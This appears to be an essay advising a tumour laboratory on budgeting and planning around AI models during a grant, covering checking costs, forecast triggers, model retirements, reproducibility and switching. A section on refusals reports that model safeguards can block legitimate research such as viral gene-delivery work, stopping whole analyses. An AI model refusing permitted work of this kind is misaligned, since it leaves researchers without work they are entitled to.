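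Running a model five times on each of 20 datasets, at $12 a run, costs the tumour laboratory $1,200. Reading the outputs is a larger expense: if the statistician needs three hours per analysis, reading one output for each dataset takes her 60 hours. According to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, on 17 November. At that pace, reading 20 outputs for every release in a single product line would take more than a quarter of her working year. She should therefore read only the outputs of models that do well on the automatic checks.

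A few tasks are worth rerunning monthly even if the group hasn't changed anything. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026), an opinion piece that argues for running models locally, recounts how Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude Code in April 2026. Users had been getting worse code from an unchanged model because the company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to be brief.

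These studies show that a private test set can reveal performance losses that don't show up in public scores. It is reasonable to infer that groups that use one make better decisions, but none of the studies tested this.

### Forecasts and triggers

A forecast log needs only a shared file. Every three months, each member writes down probabilities for a few questions with fixed resolution criteria, along with the "no change" and "trend continues" forecasts. Someone then scores any that have come due. This takes perhaps two hours a quarter. Tournaments have shown that such scores can separate good forecasters from bad ones over many questions. The case that a log improves a laboratory's budget is theoretical, based mainly on the idea that people can't reinterpret a forecast they have written down.

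A forecast affects a research plan only if someone acts on it. A trigger is an observable result, fixed in advance, that changes the plan when it occurs. For example, a plan could state, "If a permitted model passes on 18 of the 20 datasets, the analyst uses it for all new data from the following month, and the head of the laboratory decides on the reserve within 30 days." An instruction such as "Rethink staffing if AI gets much better" is too vague to use as a trigger because it doesn't specify which result would require action.

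The threshold involves a trade-off because 20 datasets are a small sample. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 68% chance of passing this test, and one that succeeds 80% of the time has a 21% chance. Requiring a second pass on 20 fresh datasets reduces the 80% model's chance to 4%, but the 90% model then fails more than half the time. One pass is enough for a change that the laboratory can reverse in a week, but a decision about someone's job warrants the second test.

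People miss even announced deadlines for replacing retired models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code for changes that replaced such models and estimated that 82% came after the developer had shut the model down. Projects that had already been through one shutdown were no more punctual at later ones. Late changes were less common when notice was longer. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice.

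Kim's figures overstate the harm, because some of the projects were no longer in active use and coders classed only 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a working product. The figures still suggest that publishing a date isn't enough. A laboratory should assign each trigger to a person and put the check in that person's calendar.

### Plans for slow, steady and fast progress

In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, a note to economics PhD students, Andrews (2026) considers three possible cases: models come to do all intellectual work better than people, improve greatly at what they already do fairly well, or level off slightly above today's ability. He thinks the third is implausible. If models surpass people at everything, investments in skill made now will be worth little, so he bases his advice on the other two cases. In both, students gain from experimenting with the tools, learning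 to check the output, and talking to the people whose problems they hope to solve.

A laboratory can sort its own spending in the same way. Collecting well-documented samples and recording how each clinic codes its treatments are useful whether progress is slow or fast. A second programmer helps mainly if progress is slow, while a much larger set of samples helps mainly if it is fast, because the laboratory could not otherwise analyse them all. The laboratory should pay for the first two now and postpone decisions on the programmer and the extra samples.

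*The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* adds that groups should choose goals by importance, since difficult goals will become easier. This is good advice for choosing a research question but risky for planning a schedule, because a grant can end while the goal is still too difficult.

Short stages let a laboratory postpone decisions. The laboratory could divide its three years into six stages of six months. Each stage would produce something useful on its own, such as a cleaned dataset or a tested method, and end with a day spent on the triggers. The funder would have to agree beforehand that the laboratory can move money between staff and samples. Stages much shorter than six months would bring few new results to review and would be too short for some experiments.

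Both the case for stages and the following warning about them are theoretical. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) models a researcher who can find new projects faster. Her time becomes more valuable, so she abandons more projects and develops the remaining ones less thoroughly. A group that reviews its plan twice a year may be tempted to do the same, and can guard against this by deciding in advance what a finished stage requires.

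### Pipelines that can change models

Developers retire models well within the length of a grant. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, which lists 22 January 2027 as the retirement date of Claude Opus 4.5, 14 months after its release. The same interval for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about 16 months. A group that adopted each model on its first day would still have to switch at least twice in three years.

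OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it lists only three months between the notice for GPT-4o and the model's shutdown. After the shutdown date, requests usually fail. Requests to some Google models go to a newer model instead, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), so the code keeps running but the answers and the bill change.

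A program can also fail silently by returning output that looks like a real result. Kim found silent failures in about 8% of genuine migrations, including a program for identifying dog breeds that returned "Golden Retriever" for every input after its model disappeared. A laboratory's pipeline should stop with an error when the model doesn't respond, and record which model produced each result.

The model's name should be in one settings file, but in 94% of the projects Kim studied, programmers had written it into the code. He also examined abstraction layers, which let a program call different developers' models through one interface. He concludes that they make switching models a smaller change but don't make it timely. His data don't clearly support the claim that the change is smaller, since projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines and those without one added eight. The projects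 with layers may have been more complicated.

The amount of work depends more clearly on the system's design. The median change was six added lines for programs that only sent prompts, 63 for agents with tools, 155 for systems that retrieved documents, and 693 for those built on a fine-tuned model, which the group had trained further on its own data. A fine-tuned model also becomes unavailable when the developer retires its base model.

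Switching models also gets faster with practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that a software company's first switch took a couple of months. After it had built a set of tests and a guide to rewriting prompts, later switches took a couple of weeks. This is one company's account of its own method, but it gives a plausible figure for planning.

### Results that outlast the model

A published method may stop working before other groups can try it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, traced 8,931 uses of named models in biomedical papers. In 42% of cases, the developer had retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years.

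The share will rise because OpenAI has since announced a January 2027 shutdown for GPT-4o, which had no shutdown date when Wolfrath and colleagues collected the dates. If all the papers that used GPT-4o fall within the two-year limit, the share would be about 56%. The researchers also used a version of GPT-4o to extract the model names for their study.

Models can become unavailable within months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 15 models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten were no longer available on the service used for the tests. The researchers could still analyse the original answers because they had saved them.

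Ordinary problems such as missing files and incomplete instructions are a bigger obstacle to reproducing such work than model retirement. They accounted for most of the difficulties in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), in which researchers started with 69 articles based on OpenAI's services and reproduced only two, both in part. A laboratory therefore solves a larger problem by archiving its code and data than by focusing only on model versions.

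The best protection is to keep the model out of the final calculation. If a model writes the code that filters the tumour samples, anyone can run that code after the model has gone. Literature screening is different, because the model's judgement is itself the data. For such work, the laboratory should save:

- the exact version name, the date and all settings
- the prompts and the software around the model
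- every raw answer, including failures
- results from an open-weight model for comparison, with a copy of its weights

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that publication venues require papers to report the model version, date and settings, and to include a comparison with an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) provides a checklist for deciding when a closed model is adequate.

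Even complete records may not allow an exact rerun. Wolfrath and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero, but Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects that setting. Anthropic preserves the weights of old models and hopes to offer them again, but acknowledges that researchers lose access in the meantime. Open weights last only if the group runs them itself. Cloudflare removed many open-weight models from its Workers AI service and redirected requests for Kimi K2.5 to a more expensive successor (*Planned model deprecations on Workers AI*, 2026).

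Findings about models also go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 newer models. They found that 44% of the effects had largely vanished and another 34% had weakened. Findings that disappeared did so after about 16 months on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. The analysis isn't peer reviewed. Developers also have a strong reason to fix famous failures, so obscure ones may last longer. Still, if the laboratory adds a check because models invent references, it should retest for invented references every year and drop the check when none turn up.

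### Refusals of legitimate work

Safeguards may block researchers whose work resembles misuse, though security researchers can often apply for access. OpenAI's *Changelog* directs users of GPT-6 Cyber to set up Daybreak, the company's programme for defenders, before their first request. OpenAI had introduced two levels of access in August 2026, with the lower one meant for most defensive work. A group that needs such a model should apply before the project starts and name a fallback in case the company refuses.

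Biologists can use their private test set to check whether a model will refuse their work. If the tumour laboratory wants to use a modified virus to carry a gene into cancer cells, a model might refuse only a few of the steps. But one refusal can stop a long analysis, just as one error can, so the laboratory should test whole jobs. It also shouldn't assume that a newer model will refuse less, because developers may tighten safeguards as models become more capable.

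### The cost of a finished analysis

A price per token doesn't determine what a run costs, because the number of tokens varies with the model and its settings. The price of a run doesn't determine the cost of a finished analysis either, since people have to check the output and repair failures. The earlier calculation of time saved becomes a cost if the laboratory prices staff time, here at $60 an hour, and adds the charge per run. For the same eight-hour analysis with three hours of checking, the results are:

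| Method | Charge per run | Success rate | Cost per finished analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | none | n/a | $480 |
| Cheaper model | $4 | 46% | $443 |
| Dearer model | $12 | 90% | $240 |

The more expensive model would still be the better choice at $200 a run. Its largest cost is the $180 for checking, so the laboratory needs to budget for the statistician's time before budgeting for tokens. The token price matters more when a program can do the checking.

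A laboratory can test whether its statistician catches every error by adding a few analyses with known faults to the ones she reviews and counting how many she finds. If she misses one in five, some of the apparent savings come from accepting wrong results.

### The case against frequent switching

With a new release every seven weeks, a group that always moved to the latest model would switch 22 times in three years. At two weeks per switch, that is 44 weeks of work, compared with four weeks for a group that switched only when its model was retired.

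Small improvements don't justify a long switch to a new model. Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 46% to 60%. If each dataset takes eight hours of work, that saves an average of 1.1 hours per dataset. A team that spends 80 hours switching would need to process 72 datasets to recover that time, and another model may have been released by then.

Switching models mid-study can also create false results. If a laboratory processes treated patients' samples with one model and untreated patients' samples with its successor, a difference between the models will look like an effect of the treatment. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined judgements of whether a document is relevant to a query, a task much like literature screening. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right. At that rate,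 if the older model had judged 320 of 400 papers correctly, the newer one would get about 90 of those 320 wrong. The figure for the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash was only 2.3%, so a minor update can be much safer.

Never switching models is also a problem, because the analyst keeps correcting mistakes that newer models no longer make and eventually has to switch at a bad time when the old model is retired. A sensible compromise is to keep one model for each study and consider switching between studies, or when the private test set shows a gain large enough to justify the work. If a developer retires a model during a study, the laboratory should rerun all the samples on the replacement. For 200 datasets at $12 each, this costs $2,400, not including the checking.

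### A three-year plan for the tumour laboratory

The laboratory's grant runs from January 2027 to December 2029. Sample collection and experiments take about 27 of the 36 months, and reading, analysis and writing take nine. Nine months is below the 17.3-month threshold for waiting, so the laboratory starts in January. It hires the analyst for all three years because in every case it needs someone who knows the data. However, it describes the job as analysis and validation instead of programming.

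It has another $150,000 for the last 18 months. The money could pay for a second analyst or for 250 samples on top of the 400 already planned. We assume that the first analyst has 2,400 hours in that period, that each dataset takes eight hours by hand, and that checking a model's version takes three. The laboratory can commit the money now or hold it until a review in June 2028, which delays hiring or collection by three months. The table shows how many datasets it would finish if the best permitted model succeeded 30%, 60% or 90% of the time:

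| Use of the $150,000 | Slow (30%) | Steady (60%) | Fast (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now to a second analyst | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Commit now to more samples | 300 | 387 | 632 |
| Decide in June 2028 | 400 | 400 | 608 |

Holding the money loses the laboratory 24 datasets if progress is fast and none otherwise, while committing to the wrong option loses up to 232. These numbers are invented. A delay longer than three months would weaken the case for waiting, so the laboratory should negotiate prices and prepare the job advertisement before the review.

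In 2027, the analyst works through the first batch of samples both by hand and with a model. This is the pilot, and it produces the records of hours per dataset that the laboratory needs to estimate its own rate of improvement. The group also starts its forecast log and agrees on these triggers:

| Observation | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted model passes on 18 of 20 datasets | Use it for new studies, with full checking, and prepare 20 fresh datasets | Analyst |
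| It passes on 18 of the fresh datasets too | Spend the reserve on samples | Head of laboratory |
| No permitted model passes on 13 by June 2028 | Spend the reserve on a second analyst | Head of laboratory |
| The developer announces a retirement | Begin side-by-side tests within two weeks | Analyst |
| Two tasks in the monthly check fail after passing before | Stop using the model until someone finds the cause | Statistician |

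If the June result falls between these limits, the laboratory holds the money for one more quarter and tests again. It forecasts the hospital's decision about patient data separately, because even a good model satisfies none of the triggers if the lawyers reject it.

In 2029, the laboratory chooses one model for the final analysis and keeps it, even if a better one is released that summer. The laboratory has the model write code that runs on its own, reruns every sample through that code, and archives the code and the raw answers before the developer's next retirement notice.
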